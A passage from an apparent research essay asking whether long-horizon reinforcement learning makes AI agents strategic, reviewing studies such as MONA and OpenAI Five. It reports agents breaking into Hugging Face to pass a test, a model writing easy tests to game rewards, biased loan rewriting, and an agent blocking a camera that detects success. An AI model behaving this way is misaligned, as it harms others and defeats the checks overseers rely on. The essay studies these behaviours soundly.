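| Scale | Not shown: nothing mattered beyond one short episode | Partly shown: they affected another company, but mostly to pass a test |
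| Coherence | Partly shown: teammates shared the work | Partly shown: hundreds pursued joint projects, with a good deal of duplicated effort |
| Flexibility | Partly shown: they coped with new layouts but learned new strategies slowly | Shown: they tried other approaches when their tasks proved impossible |

The language agents came much closer to Ngo's description of agency than the hide-and-seek agents did. The main exception is scale, since nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or that passing the test was a step towards some larger aim. But agents with small goals can still do serious harm, as these did in pursuing a goal that mattered only inside an evaluation.

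### Four possible sources of strategic behaviour

Apart from selection by long tasks, a language agent might behave strategically for at least three other reasons.

It may have learned to do so by imitation. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), Dang, Just and Jia trained four copies of Qwen3-8B, without RL, to imitate recordings of a stronger model working at the command line. They trained the copies on different amounts of each recording, from the first 4,000 tokens to the first 16,000.

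| Tokens imitated per recording | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 |

Models trained on only the beginnings of an agent's recordings tended to give up early. Those trained on more of each recording learned to recover from mistakes. The model trained on the most took longer to finish even when it succeeded, which Dang and colleagues call over-persistence. The study shows that a model can learn to persist by copying a persistent agent, but the longer recordings also supplied more training data, so length alone may not explain the improvement.

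A model may also behave ruthlessly because it is obeying its prompt. Telling a model that only results matter, or that a loophole is available, gives it a reason to be ruthless, and so does assigning it a role that people usually write as ruthless. The same model may behave quite differently under a neutral prompt, as the Qwen models did when the encouraging sentence was removed.

Flawed rewards can also produce behaviour that looks strategic. If an agent can cheat on a test in one step, RL will reinforce the cheating even in single-step episodes. RL is then selecting for finding faults in the test, and better tests could remove that selection without shortening the episodes. Long tasks might make the problem worse, because they give an agent more chances to interfere with its own evaluation.

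These explanations can all be true of the same agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned from human text, were told to break into a system as a test, and faced tasks they couldn't complete honestly. They had presumably also practised long tasks with RL. We can't determine how much each of these contributed from a record of what the agents did, however detailed.

### Training the same model with short and long horizons

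To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train copies of the same model that differ only in how far into the future their rewards extend. Several teams have run parts of this experiment.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team game that lasts about 45 minutes. They expressed the discount factor as a length of game time,

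$$H=\frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between one action and the next. A reward $H$ seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The researchers took an already skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with various horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains diminished. A 12-minute horizon requires a discount factor of about 0.9998.

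This result supports the claim that longer horizons select for better strategy, at least in a competitive game. But the team measured only wins, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent planned more in any other respect. The agent learned to gather gold and other resources when it was behind, but its designers had rewarded it for collecting them. The final agent also used resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

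Letting agents take more actions during training improves their performance on some tasks but not others. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes language agents trained with different limits on the number of actions they could take. Agents limited to five actions learned quickly, but their performance then declined. Agents with higher limits learned more slowly and behaved more randomly, but they did better on complicated websites that they had to explore and about the same on simpler ones.

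Long episodes can even favour cautious behaviour. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) mentions an experiment in which agents that received feedback only at the end of an episode settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. As with GRPO, a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps were useful, so training may miss a good long plan.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the comparison needed to test Ngo's claim. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways on the same tasks with the same rewards. Under ordinary RL, later rewards also reinforced earlier actions, while under their alternative, MONA, each action was reinforced only by its immediate reward.

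In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It was rewarded first for correct tests, then for a program that passed them. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it could earn high rewards for bad programs. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Easy tests earn no extra reward when the model writes them, so training can favour them for their effect on later rewards only if it takes those rewards into account.

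In another task, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one from the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and then decide by the tone. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

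Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in a small grid world. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box falling in. For example, if pushing in one box took 8 steps, the agent would earn 0.92. If it first blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, taking 25 steps in total, it would earn 1.75. Agents with short horizons pushed in one box as intended, while those with long enough horizons blocked the camera first.

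These experiments show that a longer horizon can, by itself, make training favour an action whose only purpose is to help a later action earn reward. But the two language tasks have just two steps each, and the researchers designed all three tasks to include such an action. They didn't test whether the ordinary RL agents had also become more strategic in other tasks. A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might still pursue a long plan because of a character it acquired in some other way.

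Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on a modern language model. It would train several copies of one pretrained model in the same varied environments, with the same prompts and amount of computation. Some copies would have episodes lasting minutes and others days, and tools or money gathered early would be useful later only in the long episodes. Half of each group would train with carefully checked rewards and half with flawed ones. Another copy would only imitate successful long runs.

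The researchers would then test all the copies in unfamiliar environments with neutral prompts. They could check whether a copy gathers resources its task doesn't require, or keeps working after it has finished the task. If only the copies trained on long episodes did so, even with well-checked rewards, that would directly support Ngo's claim. If the copy that imitated long runs did the same, selection by RL would not be necessary to produce this behavior.
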